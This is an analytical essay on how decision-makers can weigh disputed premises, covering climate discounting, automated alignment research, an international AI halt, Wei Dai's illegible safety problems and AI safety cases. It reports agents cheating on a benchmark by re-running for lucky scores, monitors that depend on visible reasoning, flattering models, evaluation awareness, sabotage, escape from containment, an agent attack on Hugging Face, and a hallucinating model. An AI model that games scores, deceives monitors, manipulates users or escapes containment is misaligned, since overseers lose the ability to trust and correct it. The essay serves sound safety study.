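Nordhaus defends his approach by comparing it with what people do. If investments earn 5.5%, then $4 invested today grows to about $1,000 in a century. Spending $50 now to prevent $1,000 of damage a century from now would leave future people poorer than investing the $50 for them. He also insists that δ and η be chosen together so that the model matches observed returns and growth. With a return of 5.5% and growth of 2%, an η of 1 requires a δ of 3.5%. Keeping Stern's δ of 0.1% requires raising η to 2.7, which gives much less weight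 to a dollar in the hands of richer descendants.

Nordhaus adds that Stern's ethics are not the only reasonable kind. We might owe each generation at least as much total capital as we inherited, or give priority to the poorest generation, which would probably be our own. He also tests Stern's values on an invented case in which a "wrinkle" in the climate will cost 0.01% of output every year from 2200 onwards. By the review's method, it would be worth giving up 15% of a year's world consumption today to prevent that loss, which he considers absurd.

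Stern's defenders reply that a permanent loss, however small, falls on vastly more people than a single payment does, so the result may be less absurd than it looks. They add that market returns reflect the choices of people alive now, because people born in 2100 can't take part. The example of the $4 investment also assumes that someone will actually set the money aside for a century and hand it over.

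Other economists doubted that either rate deserved much confidence. Weitzman (2007), in *A Review of The Stern Review on the Economics of Climate Change*, was sceptical of Stern's formal analysis, but thought economists were much less sure which interest rate to use than the debate suggested. If a minister gives each rate an even chance of being right, the damage is worth the average of the two values, about $125. A single rate of 2.1% would give the same result, which is much closer to Stern's rate than to Nordhaus's. (This works if she is unsure what investments will earn. It's less clear that she should average two moral views in the same way.)

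A conditional summary of this debate would have helped a minister. If people in 2100 count about as much as we do, and an extra dollar is worth only moderately less to them because they are richer, she should cut emissions sharply now. If climate policy should earn the same return as other investments, she should start with modest cuts and make deeper ones later. She should put a price on carbon in either case, since Nordhaus praises that part of the review and calls the review's results "fundamentally correct in sign if not in size".

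### "AI systems will do the alignment research"

Jan Leike proposes building a model about as good as a human at alignment research and letting it solve the harder problem. This is a serious proposal, and it depends on the premises that people can measure success and check the results, including the answers to any philosophical questions alignment raises.

*Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, an August 2026 study from Anthropic by Chen, Wen and Kirchner, provides evidence on the first of these. In the study, agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten kinds of misbehaviour, including deception, sycophancy and revealing private information. Five agents at a time read the literature, proposed ways of training a small model to behave better, tested each one for about half an hour on a single chip, and saw the score before trying again. A run lasted up to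 48 hours.

The score was the share of the "safety gap" that a method closed:

(new score − original score) / (perfect score − original score)

Each kind of misbehaviour had three to five tests, and the agents tried to raise the geometric mean of the share of the gap closed on each test. The geometric mean is lower than the ordinary average when results are uneven. If a method closes 90%, 90% and 10% of the gap on three tests, the ordinary average is 63% but the geometric mean is 43%. If it makes no progress on one test, the overall score is zero.

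Anthropic reports that the agents closed between 26% and 96% of the gap, depending on the misbehaviour. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen and on models up to 4.7 times as large. So for these ten problems, automated researchers made real progress by a measure they couldn't easily game.

The comparison with people is less impressive than it first appears. On deception, the agents closed 85% of the gap, while proposals from six experienced researchers closed 20% on average. But this compares the agents' best methods with the average human proposal. Anthropic puts Claude's best method 20% ahead of the best human one. The researchers also had at most eight hours and couldn't revise their ideas after seeing a score. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the agents' result is the best of roughly 150 attempts, so some of it is luck.

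Measurement becomes harder outside those ten problems. The study's paper version, *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026), has a better title because it includes the premise that the failures are "well-characterized", meaning that somebody already knows about them and has built good tests for them. A new or very rare failure has no test, so the agents would have no score to improve. Some failures may appear only after days of autonomous work, which makes each attempt slow. The researchers also didn't check whether the improvements last after a lot of further training on other tasks.

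One experiment in the paper comes closer to the real plan. In 60 hours, Claude Sonnet 5 brought an early version of Opus 4.8, a slightly stronger model, to an alignment score of 65%. The version Anthropic released scored 72%. This is encouraging, since Sonnet used only about 2,400 training examples. But the 65% score came from Petri, an automated audit, and Sonnet was trying to raise that score. In the main experiments, Petri was an independent check.

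The study largely avoids the question of whether people can check the results. Chen and colleagues chose problems where "an objective benchmark, not a fallible human" decides whether a fix works. People still have to choose the benchmarks, and an AI model grades some of the answers. People didn't check the agents' honesty directly either. A monitor that also ran on Opus 4.8 found cheating in 39 of 1,601 attempts (2.4%). In most of these, the agent re-ran the same model in the hope of a lucky score. Anthropic is "cautiously optimistic" that the monitor caught most of the cheating, because Opus 4.8's misbehaviour still tends to show in its written reasoning. The company warns that this may not hold for later models.

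Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute explain in *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) why checking may get harder even if automated researchers aren't trying to sabotage anything. Much alignment research consists of judgements with no clear standard of success, such as how far a test result applies to a more capable model, and human reviewers make systematic mistakes on these. Training an automated researcher to win reviewers' approval would remove the errors they notice and leave the ones they miss. In most sciences later experiments would expose those errors, but in alignment a developer might discover one only after releasing a misaligned system.

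Bowkis and colleagues also worry about how evidence adds up. Suppose ten studies conclude that a new model is safe, and each has a 10% chance of being wrong. If the errors are independent, the chance that all ten are wrong is one in ten billion. But if all ten assume that the model didn't recognise the tests, and that assumption has a 10% chance of being false, the chance that all ten are wrong is about 10%. (Critics found a similar weakness in an American reactor safety study of the 1970s.) Using copies of one model to do the studies would add to this risk, because copies tend to make the same mistakes.

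The premise about philosophical questions has the least support. The benchmarks already contain some moral judgements. Chen and colleagues define a privacy violation as using personal information where the model "should not". Once people have decided what that covers, an agent can train a model to comply. No such test exists for whose values a model should serve or whether the model has interests of its own. An AI system might produce an excellent argument about either question, but if people judge the argument by how convincing it is, they may reward persuasion rather than truth.

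Supporters can reply that automated researchers needn't answer those questions and could instead aim for a model that accepts correction and leaves moral questions to people. This plan is more modest, but it adds the premise that people will keep enough time and control to answer the moral questions.

A laboratory's board could therefore hear the proposal as two conditional claims. If we can already test for the failures that matter most, automated researchers can probably reduce them quickly and cheaply. If nobody has a test for the dangerous failure, or reviewers can't recognise a wrong answer, the August study gives little reason to rely on automated researchers.

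### "Halt development internationally"

MIRI's proposal to shut down frontier development worldwide also depends on premises that its opponents and supporters seldom separate.

One premise is about how hard it is to make AI safe. The case for a halt is strongest if developers can't make much more capable systems safe with present methods, at least not before competitors build such systems. Someone who shares Leike's optimism could accept every other premise and still reject a halt as unnecessary.

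Another premise is about enforcement. Frontier training currently needs large data centres full of specialised chips from a few companies, so governments have some chance of finding and monitoring these centres. But better algorithms reduce the computing power needed to reach a given level of ability, so monitors would have to look for smaller and smaller projects. The major powers would also have to agree, and keep believing their rivals were complying.

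The premise that gets the least attention is about how researchers would use the time gained. Ten extra years help if they make progress in them. If researchers mainly need more capable models to study, a halt would delay their research as well as the danger. But if present models are already useful researchers, as the August study suggests for some problems, they could keep working during the halt. Evidence for the automation plan can therefore also strengthen the case for a halt.

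An invented example shows how these premises combine. An adviser thinks the chance of catastrophe is 25% if companies carry on. She thinks a halt that holds would reduce it to 10% by allowing extra research, but that a halt that breaks down would raise it to 35%, because development would continue in secret with less care. If h is the chance that the halt holds, the overall risk with a halt is 10% × h + 35% × (1 − h), which is below 25% only if h is above 40%.

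| Adviser's view | If companies carry on | If the halt holds | If the halt breaks down | The halt lowers the risk if its chance of holding is above |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worried | 25% | 10% | 35% | 40% |
| Worried, but sees no use for the extra time | 25% | 25% | 35% | Never |
| Very pessimistic | 90% | 50% | 95% | 11% |

The very pessimistic adviser can support even a treaty that will probably fail, because she thinks a failed treaty would make things only slightly worse. The worried adviser has to know a good deal about enforcement before supporting a treaty. This is one reason people at 25% and 90% may not be able to campaign for the same halt.

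The table leaves out the harm that waiting could do. If advanced AI would have cured diseases, a long halt would mean that some people now alive die of them. Whether to accept those deaths to protect future generations is a moral question much like the one that divided Stern and Nordhaus, and a government answers it whether it adopts or rejects a halt.

### When the list of premises gets too long

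Every argument has more premises than anyone could list. The automation plan also assumes that the company stays solvent, that the power stays on and that we can learn something about the future from past experiments. A legislator who gets forty premises may give up, or do nothing until somebody proves them all, and a lobbyist who wants delay can always find another to dispute.

Advisers can avoid most of this by asking, for each premise, whether the decision would change if that premise were false. In the climate dispute, δ matters a great deal to someone setting the level of a carbon price, but hardly at all to someone deciding whether to have one. The worried adviser would support a halt if it had a 60% or 80% chance of holding, but not if it had a 30% chance. She should tell a minister that her recommendation depends on that chance being above 40%, and can leave the rest of the calculation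 to an appendix. Readers can use Carlsmith's multiplied steps in the same way, by changing one number and seeing whether the answer crosses a threshold that matters to them.

The relevant premises also depend on who is deciding. A hospital considering whether to let an AI agent edit patient records needs to know whether the agent's test results apply to the hospital's systems and whether staff could undo a mistake, but it doesn't need a view on superintelligence.

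Some choices don't depend on the disputed premises. Manski calls a policy *dominated* if another available policy does better in every scenario that the decision-maker thinks possible. If an agent never needs to delete backups, giving it permission to do so is worse than withholding it, whoever is right about alignment, so a board can reject the permission without hearing that argument. Manski says decision theory offers several reasonable ways to choose among policies that aren't dominated, but no single right one.

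Advisers who test premises only one at a time can miss combinations that change the conclusion. Suppose the worried adviser expects the halt to have a 60% chance of holding, which gives an overall risk of 20%. If that chance is really 50%, the overall risk is 22.5%. If instead the extra research would reduce the risk only to 16%, rather than 10%, the overall risk is 23.6%. The halt still helps in either case. But if both are true, the overall risk is 25.5%, and the halt makes matters slightly worse. Neither premise would make a short list by itself, so she has to vary them together. She should also show the list to someone who opposes the halt and ask which premise is missing.

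## The case for warning about problems that leaders cannot see

An opponent can point out a missing premise only if she has thought of it. A handful of specialists may know of serious problems that they haven't managed to explain, and other serious problems may not have occurred to anybody. A board could then deal with every problem on its list and still release a dangerous system.

Wei Dai, a computer engineer known for an early design for digital money, has built an argument on this possibility. In *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems* (Dai, 2025), posted on LessWrong in November 2025, he calls a safety problem *legible* if company leaders and policymakers can recognise and understand it. An *illegible* problem is obscure, hard to follow or in a blind spot that many people share. (He says this is a simplification, because problems really lie on a spectrum.)

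### Dai's argument

Dai assumes that leaders are unlikely to release a system, or let others release it, while a problem they recognise appears unsolved. He also assumes that some serious problems are illegible to leaders, who may well release a system before those problems are solved. If so, researchers who solve a recognised problem remove an obstacle to release, which leaves less time to solve the problems that leaders have not noticed.

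Dai concludes that work on well-understood safety problems may do little to prevent a catastrophe, and may even make one more likely, much as work on more capable AI does. He argues that getting leaders to understand an obscure problem is "almost as good as solving it", because they will then wait for a solution. He also thinks it is better than trying to solve the problem directly, because a researcher who solves a problem that nobody recognises still has to persuade a company to use the solution.

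The argument depends heavily on its first premise, as an invented example shows. A company faces two problems. Its board understands one, which will take four years to solve, while the other is hidden and will take six. Extra researchers could solve the understood problem in two years.

| What specialists do | If the board waits for solutions to the problems it recognises | If competition forces a release after three years |
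|---|---|---|
| Carry on as before | Release after 4 years, with the hidden problem unsolved | Neither problem solved |
| Solve the understood problem faster | Release after 2 years, with the hidden problem unsolved | Understood problem solved |
| Explain the hidden problem to the board | Release after 6 years, with both problems solved | Neither problem solved |

If the board waits, explaining the hidden problem is by far the best choice, and working faster on the understood problem is the worst. If the board can't wait, explaining achieves nothing and only ordinary safety research helps.

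Dai says the argument came to him after he had been wondering why he felt bad that Joe Carlsmith, the philosopher who made the six-step estimate of catastrophe, was joining Anthropic to work on alignment. Dai had long wanted more philosophers in the field, but he realised that he wanted them to work on problems that others couldn't see. In a reply on the Effective Altruism Forum, he asks philosophers to focus on explaining such problems, since solving them directly is very hard.

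He applies the same reasoning to campaigners. He thinks the Machine Intelligence Research Institute overemphasizes one danger, a takeover by misaligned AI. If somebody announced a breakthrough in alignment, officials who had heard only about that danger would see no further reason to hold back, even if other serious problems remained.

### Problems that Dai wants leaders to understand

Dai's post gave no examples, because he expected most readers to dismiss any truly obscure problem as unreal. Many readers asked for them, and five days later he published *Problems I've Tried to Legibilize* (Dai, 2025), a list of problems he had spent years trying to explain. Some are very abstract, such as the possibility of influencing universes much larger than our own, but others are easier to explain to a board.

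One such problem is that power supplied by AI may distort people's values. Machine-learning systems often fail in situations unlike those they were trained on, a problem researchers call *distributional shift*, and Dai thinks human values could fail in a similar way. For example, a chief executive might have AI agents that carry out every lawful instruction without arguing. Without them, she would have needed her managers' cooperation to put staff under constant surveillance, and some of them would have talked her out of it. The agents would pass any test of whether they do what she intends, but such a test would not detect that her intentions had changed.

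A 2026 essay on artificial superintelligence (ASI), *Extreme concentration of power over ASI has non-obvious advantages*, disputes the idea that power corrupts and argues that secure power "probably purifies". It claims that past rulers did most of their harm because they feared rivals, wanted scarce wealth or believed advisers who lied to them. It argues that someone with no rivals and an honest superintelligent adviser would have none of these pressures, and would probably become kinder over time. It puts the chance that one such ruler would bring good or very good outcomes at 90–99%.

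*How risky would it be to make powerful AI obey one or a few people?* acknowledges that nobody has ever held that kind of power, so history offers only indirect evidence. Its main historical example is Russian serfdom, which the author learned about entirely by asking two AI models. A critic in the essay's discussion replies that extreme comfort often makes people complacent, and that moral progress tends to come from hard work and unpleasant emotions. Even by the optimistic author's figures, the chance of a very bad outcome could be as high as 10%.

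Dai's list also includes manipulation, intended or not. Directors know about fraudulent emails, but an honest product could also cause harm. If developers reward a model for answers that users like, it may learn to flatter them, and over months of daily use it could change what they believe or want. Dai also describes manipulation as an adversarial attack, the term for a small change to a picture that makes image-recognition software misidentify what it shows. People may have similar weak spots, which a system could find by trying many ways of making the same point.

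A company can train its model not to lie, but the model can still mislead people with true statements. It can't avoid persuading people, because good advice persuades too, so somebody has to decide which ways of changing a person's mind are legitimate. In *Wei Dai's Shortform*, a running thread of comments, Dai suggests that a defence against such manipulation may require "solving metaphilosophy", or understanding what philosophical reasoning is and when it works. He thinks this could take several decades or more. A defence may not need that much, since regulators already restrict misleading advertising without any theory of good reasoning. But regulators can usually follow an advertiser's arguments, and they may not be able to follow an AI system's.

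Dai has recently written most about how competent AI systems are at philosophy. One reason this competence matters is the plan to have AI systems do alignment research, which involves philosophical questions whose answers nobody has a way to test. A system that was excellent at science and persuasion but poor at philosophy could lead people into serious moral mistakes without anyone noticing.

Dai compares AI companies to a firm trying to build a fusion reactor with engineers but no physicists. The only professional philosopher he knew of on an AI company's staff was Amanda Askell at Anthropic. The comparison is imperfect because physicists largely agree about how fusion works, while philosophers disagree about most of the questions a company would hire them to answer.

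Making models better at philosophy has its own dangers. In the LessWrong discussion of Dai's list, a commenter points out that philosophers need to reason precisely and notice when they are confused, and that these skills would make an AI system more capable at almost everything. Dai agrees that this is a major risk. He adds that developers could much more easily make a model seem good at philosophy than make it actually good, which would give people false confidence. He would therefore rather pause AI development first and improve models' philosophical ability later.

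Academic philosophy also gives some support to the premise that alignment researchers overlook serious problems. *Evolutionary debunking and value alignment*, by Dale and Saad, takes up a question that ethicists have long debated but alignment research had left out. If evolution gave people moral beliefs because those beliefs helped them survive, the beliefs may not be true, and an AI system that shares people's values may share their errors.

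### Whether solving known problems brings release forward

A commenter on Dai's post calls his first premise the "halt assumption" and doubts it. Anyone could see in 2025 that alignment was unsolved, but development continued. About a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler", the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with the company. Another commenter expects that competition would push companies to release a system even if someone had clearly shown a 20% chance of catastrophic safety problems.

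Dai replies that the argument still holds if it covers only the problems that would delay a release. He thinks that for most AI companies these include a model that says it wants to exterminate humanity, or one that helps terrorists make biological weapons on request. Solving those problems would still bring the release forward.

This makes the argument more defensible but much narrower. If a known problem wouldn't delay a release, solving it doesn't bring the release forward, even on Dai's reasoning. A critic gives the example of the document that sets out how Anthropic's models should behave. Anthropic would be very unlikely to postpone a model because that document was mediocre, so a philosopher who improves it makes the model safer without speeding up its release. The same doubt applies to Dai's alternative, because explaining a hidden problem gains time only if leaders who understood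 it would wait for a solution.

Another commenter is suspicious of any argument that people should not do something good because others will respond badly. Dai answers that many people in AI safety already accept such an argument against research that makes AI more capable, which is dangerous only if someone deploys the result too early or fails to secure it. The commenter worries instead that work on known problems often makes the hidden ones worse, and gives the example of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), in which developers train a model to give answers that people rate highly. The faults that people miss would remain, as with automated researchers trained to please reviewers.

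Paul Christiano, who helped develop RLHF, has defended work of this kind. In Dai's paraphrase, Christiano thinks researchers may have to learn to align current models before they can align systems too capable for people to supervise directly. Work on an easily understood problem would then be necessary for solving an obscure one. Dai questions whether solving the obscure problem depends on that earlier work, and asks whether some even more obscure problem would be safer and more valuable to work on.

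Christiano's defence is convincing where there is such a dependency, because researchers who skip the first problem will never solve the second. It is weaker for a problem like the chief executive's changing values, because better training methods for today's models would tell researchers very little about her.

### Whether the hidden problems matter

Some problems may be obscure because they don't matter. A commenter on Dai's list would rank problems by how plausibly someone can describe them leading to catastrophe, assuming that the AI system is otherwise aligned and lets people correct it. If people have discussed a problem for years and nobody has produced a clear story of how it leads to catastrophe, it is probably "terminally illegible", meaning that it will never cause one. The commenter suggests that researchers record the hours they spend trying to write such a story.

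Dai may be right that people dismiss examples of obscure problems, but that doesn't answer this objection, because people would also dismiss examples of imaginary ones. The commenter asks for one problem that once seemed esoteric and later turned out to have a convincing path to catastrophe. A good candidate is an AI system that behaves well only because it recognises that it is being tested. A decade ago this was mostly a thought experiment, but by 2026 developers were measuring evaluation awareness and reporting it in system cards.

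That example also partly supports the view that serious problems will become obvious as models improve. If that view is right, advisers have less need to warn about hidden problems now. But researchers can measure evaluation awareness in a laboratory before it does much harm. They may not be able to catch a model that gradually changes what millions of people want that early.

The same commenter thinks most of the philosophical problems Dai raises could wait until people have built a very capable AI system, provided it is *corrigible*, meaning that people can still correct it. Dai replies that he finds human morality itself "scary". He thinks people competing for status often exaggerate arbitrary parts of what they value, sometimes with frightening results. A corrigible system would leave these people in charge of correcting it.

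The commenter accepts that this is a real disadvantage, but thinks it may be the only major one and easier to deal with than Dai assumes. Corrigibility seems a good answer for questions that nobody needs to settle soon, such as how to influence larger universes. It works less well for power and manipulation. People whose values a system had already changed might not correct it, because they would no longer see anything wrong.

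### Leaders who understand but won't act

Dai's approach also assumes that leaders would act differently if they understood more, which one commenter no longer believes. The commenter writes that even if somebody gave AI companies a complete solution to the philosophical problems, "they wouldn't take it", because the market rewards other things. A chief executive who slowed down would face pressure from investors, lose the job or fall behind competitors. The commenter would rather put pressure on the companies from outside, through protests, lawsuits and social disapproval of their employees, and spread control of AI more widely.

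Another commenter replies that the heads of the main AI companies would gladly accept a solution to loss of control, since they would be among the victims. That is a good answer for dangers that threaten everyone, but it is less reassuring about dangers that fall mainly on other people. For example, an executive who enjoys her new power has little reason to fund research into whether it is changing her.

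Dai is unsure how far these conflicts are mistakes. If people's values would converge after enough reflection, someone who takes power at everyone else's expense is making a mistake, and might come to see it. He also argues that people should be uncertain about their own values, including how selfish to be, and that this is a reason not to put society at risk by grabbing power. Some leaders may never be open to this reasoning, but Dai hopes the people who build AI advisers will be. He doubts spreading control of AI would help, because the average person is probably no more concerned about these questions than the head of an AI company.

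### Telling leaders that unseen problems probably exist

At the end of his list, Dai admits to some hopelessness about explaining every item to the people who need to understand it. He then suggests an approach that came out of a discussion with another forum user, Will Petillo. Advisers could tell leaders that there are probably important safety problems that neither group can see. Basing decisions about developing or releasing AI only on the visible problems would therefore be very risky.

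Dai cites his own argument as evidence that people miss important things. He was struck that nobody seemed to have written down such a simple argument in two or three decades of discussion about AI risk. Another commenter thought the main idea was already in a 2023 talk by the researcher Buck Shlegeris, so this example may be weaker than Dai believed.

A board can't do much with the warning alone, because it will be true however careful the company has been. If the possibility of unseen problems were enough to stop a release, the company could never release anything. Delay may have unseen problems too, such as customers moving to a less careful competitor whose faults are even harder to discover.

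Directors can make the warning more useful by asking how often it has been right. They could ask how many serious faults in the company's last model went unlisted before its release. If four out of ten did, directors have little reason to think this year's list is complete.

Leaders could also ask two teams to look for problems separately and then compare the results, which is how biologists estimate the number of fish in a lake. Suppose one team finds 12 serious problems and the other finds 10, with 6 on both lists. The second team found half of the problems on the first team's list, so its 10 are probably about half of all the serious problems, which suggests a total of about 20. Together the teams found 16, so about four remain that neither has found.

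This calculation works only if the teams search independently. Teams with similar training will tend to find the same problems and miss the same ones. If 8 of the problems had been on both lists, the estimated total would be 15, and the teams would seem to have missed only one. The calculation also can't count problems that everyone overlooks, which worry Dai most. At least one team should therefore include people who think differently from the developer's own staff, such as philosophers, historians and critics of the company.

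The warning supports some precautions more than others. A filter that blocks questions about biological weapons protects against one known danger. Releasing a model to a few customers first, and keeping the ability to withdraw it, gives the company some protection against problems that nobody has described. A customer gets similar protection by keeping enough trained staff to do the work without the model.

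### Telling a real problem from an invented one

An adviser who warns of a specific hidden problem is harder to assess. One commenter on Dai's original post asks how anyone can tell who is clarifying an important problem and who is wasting time, and says this difficulty is what makes a problem illegible. Another suggests four reasons people may fail to see a problem. A board can ask the adviser which reason applies, and then for something it can check.

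| Why people don't see the problem | What the board can ask for |
|---|---|
| It affects only future systems | The ability that would cause it, and any mild form of it in today's models |
| It takes many steps to explain | Every step in writing, for a sceptic to attack |
| People hold a mistaken assumption about present systems | The assumption, and a way to test it |
| It is emotionally or politically inconvenient | The opinion of someone with nothing to lose by admitting it |

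These questions have fairly good answers for manipulation, because models already flatter their users and researchers can measure how much. Evidence that AI-granted power would corrupt people is harder to produce, but a company could study whether managers with obedient AI agents make harsher decisions than managers who have to persuade their staff. A board can reasonably leave the possibility of influencing larger universes to philosophers, because it gives the board nothing to check and no decision to change.

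These questions work better for some people than for others. Some find it obvious that humans could gradually lose influence as AI takes over their work, while others think the danger disappears if the systems are aligned. Both groups may read the same step-by-step argument and still disagree about whether the problem is real. A board that hears both sides can at least find the step they disagree on and ask what evidence would change either side's mind.

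Dai hopes that AI advisers will eventually explain obscure problems to leaders, but such advisers could also describe problems that don't exist. When he asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a 2025 model, to comment on his post and its discussion, it described a contribution from Paul Christiano that didn't exist. After Dai corrected it, the model produced an apology and a new account with detailed arguments from other well-known researchers. Dai posted this too, as an example of the model's "wild hallucinations". A board that gets a warning from an AI adviser should therefore check the sources before considering the argument.

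If the board still can't tell whether a problem is real, it can pay for a few months of research. Before the work starts, the adviser should say what result would persuade her to drop the warning. If no result would, the board has no reason to expect the research to settle the question.

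## The case for an argument that decision-makers can test

An adviser who says in advance what would make her drop a warning gives the board something to test. Safety engineers also expect a testable argument from a company that wants to run a dangerous system. The company writes down why it believes the system is safe, with evidence for each step, and others look for steps that fail.

*Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) describes a *safety case* as a defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe for a particular use, and notes its history in safety-critical industries. After a fire on the Piper Alpha oil platform killed 167 people in 1988, for instance, Britain began requiring a safety case from every offshore operator.

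A rating such as "very low" gives a board only the conclusion, and a system card gives it mostly test results. A safety case has to show how the test results support the conclusion. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) proposes that developers of the most capable models should be able to explain why they think their systems are safe enough to develop or deploy.

### Claims, arguments, evidence and doubts

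Suppose a bank wants an AI agent to answer customers' emails and issue small refunds. An invented safety case for the agent might look like this:

| Part | Example |
|---|---|
| Main claim | The agent will not cost the bank more than £200,000 before staff can stop it |
| Supporting claims | No refund can exceed £100; the agent handles at most 2,000 emails a day; staff review its refunds every evening |
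| Argument | 2,000 refunds of £100 come to £200,000, so one day's losses cannot exceed that |
| Evidence | Engineers tried to issue larger refunds and the payment system refused |
| Ground for doubt | The agent might split one large refund into many small ones |

Engineers call a reason for doubt a *defeater* because, if true, it would defeat part of the argument. Here the bank can deal with it by limiting refunds to one per email. If it can't, the doubt stays in the document for the directors to see.

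The bank might also report that the agent made 10 mistakes in a trial on 5,000 old emails, which suggests about four a day. The trial is evidence about normal losses only if next month's emails resemble the old ones, and they won't if fraudsters learn to write emails that fool the agent. But the £200,000 limit would still hold, because it doesn't depend on the agent's judgement. A director who can accept a loss of that size doesn't need to know how easily people can fool the agent.

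### A safety case with the missing research marked

A safety case that relies on the AI system's own good behaviour is much harder to write. In *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025) tried to work out what one would need. They define an alignment safety case as an argument that a system won't choose to do something extremely harmful even though it could.

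The imagined system does AI research inside an AI company, slightly better than people can. The danger is that it sabotages the work by reporting false results. One copy advises researchers but can't run code. Another runs experiments in an offline data centre for perhaps 12 hours and sends back something like a research paper. The data centre is then wiped.

The developer would train the system through debate. One AI system breaks its answer into smaller claims, and another estimates how likely each claim is to be true. They keep narrowing the dispute until a human can judge a single piece of it, and training rewards them according to the result. The developer hopes that answering honestly is the winning strategy, even on questions too hard for the human to judge as a whole.

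The sketch rests on four claims. In the third column are the things that still have to be true for each one.

| Claim | In plain words | What it depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Training has reached an approximate equilibrium of the debate game | Both debaters play about as well as they can | Neither has avoided trying a winning strategy so that training won't reinforce it |
| At that equilibrium, the system makes mistakes in no more than a small fraction of cases | Good debaters are mostly honest | Nobody can win with a false argument whose flaw is too hard to find, and human judges usually reward correct answers |
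| The error rate stays below a set limit during use | The system remains mostly honest at work | Debate training continues as the work changes |
| At that error rate, the system cannot cause unacceptable harm | A few bad answers do little damage | The data centre is secure, and no small group of decisions can do much harm |

The fourth claim rests on a simple calculation. If one decision can cause at most ρ in damage, and the system makes k decisions before retraining corrects a fault, the total damage before the correction is at most ρ × k. With a limit of $1,000 per decision and 50 decisions, the total is at most $50,000. But if a single decision could release a copy of the system onto the internet, ρ would be enormous and even a tiny error rate would be too high.

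Buhl and colleagues don't know how to establish everything in the third column. They have some early ideas for showing that a model hasn't held back winning strategies, but no reliable method. Debate has helped judges in experiments where the debaters had information the judges lacked, but this benefit hasn't carried over to cases where everyone has much the same information. Buhl and colleagues conclude that nobody can yet make a strong alignment argument from the sketch.

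That conclusion is useful, though it may sound like a failure. A research funder can read down the column to see what to pay for, and a board can see which claim an event casts doubt on. For example, the July attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's supposedly isolated agents is evidence against the fourth claim but has little bearing on whether debate rewards honesty.

### OpenAI's position

OpenAI changed its stance on these documents after the attack. In *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September 2026, it wrote that developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, the stage that rewards a model for success. It said this documentation would ideally amount to a full safety case, which it called an "aspirational north star".

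Unlike the bank, a company training a model can test only the half-trained version, while its case for continuing is about a more capable model that doesn't exist yet. OpenAI tries to deal with this in its guidelines by covering training that discourages misbehaviour, containment in case that fails, and live monitoring in case the containment fails too. 卜 reports in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则* that an urgent alert would automatically pause training if nobody acknowledged it in time. The company would also need a plan for pausing every affected run if a newly discovered fault undermined the safety case.

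According to The Indian Express's *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer in three key ways*, the guidelines cover only this kind of training, not the use of the finished model inside or outside the company. Seven weeks later, OpenAI went further, writing in *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) that it had introduced safety cases and that a model must pass a safety review before moving from research to internal use and from there to customers. A committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board "may" oversee those decisions, and its members should want to know when they are required to do so.

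thezvi, in *Astra 6.1 Pulled As Insufficiently Aligned*, calls the September guidelines a good list to aspire to and far better than current practice. He doesn't think that following all of them would produce an adequate safety case for a sufficiently advanced system.

### What the person who decides has to understand

A company can produce an excellent safety case that its directors don't understand. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions*, published in August, think this is becoming more likely, because companies are deciding faster and AI systems can now write convincing documents. They propose that whoever approves a system should have to show understanding of four things:

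- the argument that the system is safe
- the system itself and the setting where it will work
- the decision, including what follows if it is wrong
- why this is the decision to make, rather than some alternative

The last of these can make the others irrelevant. The bank's directors might understand the refund agent perfectly and never ask whether it should only draft refunds for staff to approve.

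Nobody can understand a complicated system without simplifying it, so Barrett and colleagues also ask whether the simplifications are "true enough" for the decision. They take the idea from the philosopher Catherine Elgin, who calls such useful simplifications *felicitous falsehoods*. The London Underground map, for example, gets the distances wrong, which makes it easier to plan a train journey but harder to decide whether to walk. In AI safety, people often treat an AI agent as a dishonest employee. This helps in deciding which files to lock, but it could mislead a board about how quickly staff must react, since an agent can do a great deal of damage in the time an employee takes to open a file.

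The decision-maker then writes a *Personal Understanding Statement*, in which she claims to understand enough to make this decision. She supports the claim by showing five abilities. The questions below are invented examples for a director of the bank.

| Ability | What the bank could ask her |
|---|---|
| Explain | Why does the bank think its losses will stay below £200,000? Answer without notes or an AI assistant. |
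| Reason | Which claims does that conclusion depend on most? |
| Predict | What happens to the limit if staff review the refunds every second day? |
| Challenge | Here is a plausible summary of the safety case with a mistake in its logic. Where is it? |
| Revise | What would have to change before the agent could issue refunds of £1,000? |

A director who has read only the summary can probably answer the first question. She is more likely to get stuck on the third, whose answer is that the limit doubles to £400,000.

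She also records what she doesn't understand and whether her decision depends on it. She may not know how a language model produces a sentence, but that doesn't matter for the refund limit. Her decision does depend on whether the evening review would catch a fault, so if she doesn't know that, she has to find out, explain why she is justified in trusting somebody who knows, or decline to approve the agent.

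I think this record is the most useful part of the method, and a board could adopt it without the rest. It gives directors a respectable way to write "I didn't follow this, and it matters", which they seldom have.

### The two trials

Barrett and colleagues first tried the method on a fictional robotics company that wanted an AI agent to write code for robots working alongside people. Four team members spent 12 weeks on it, some playing the experts who write the safety case and others playing the decision-maker.

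They began with a real document, Google DeepMind's argument that its Gemini 2.5 model couldn't cause severe harm by scheming. It was of little use to a customer because it covered use inside Google, with Google's own oversight. The DeepMind team also took "severe harm" to mean losses above $1 billion, while the robotics company wanted to keep losses below $10 million. They suggest that developers give customers a safety case for the model as a component, listing the conditions under which it holds, as makers of industrial parts already do. They know of no such case that rests on the model being aligned.

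By the end, the team had listed 18 doubts about its own safety case. One was that nobody had explained where the target of a 1-in-10,000 risk came from. Another, which the team thought more evidence couldn't settle, was that working with the agent for a long time might change how employees behave in ways nobody can foresee. The fictional chief executive's decision also changed, from whether to use the agent to whether to pay for more safeguards and evidence first.

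The other trial concerned a much larger question, whether a superintelligent AI built with anything like present methods would kill everyone, as Yudkowsky and Soares argue in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. This time the team only sketched how the method would apply to one interpretation of the argument.

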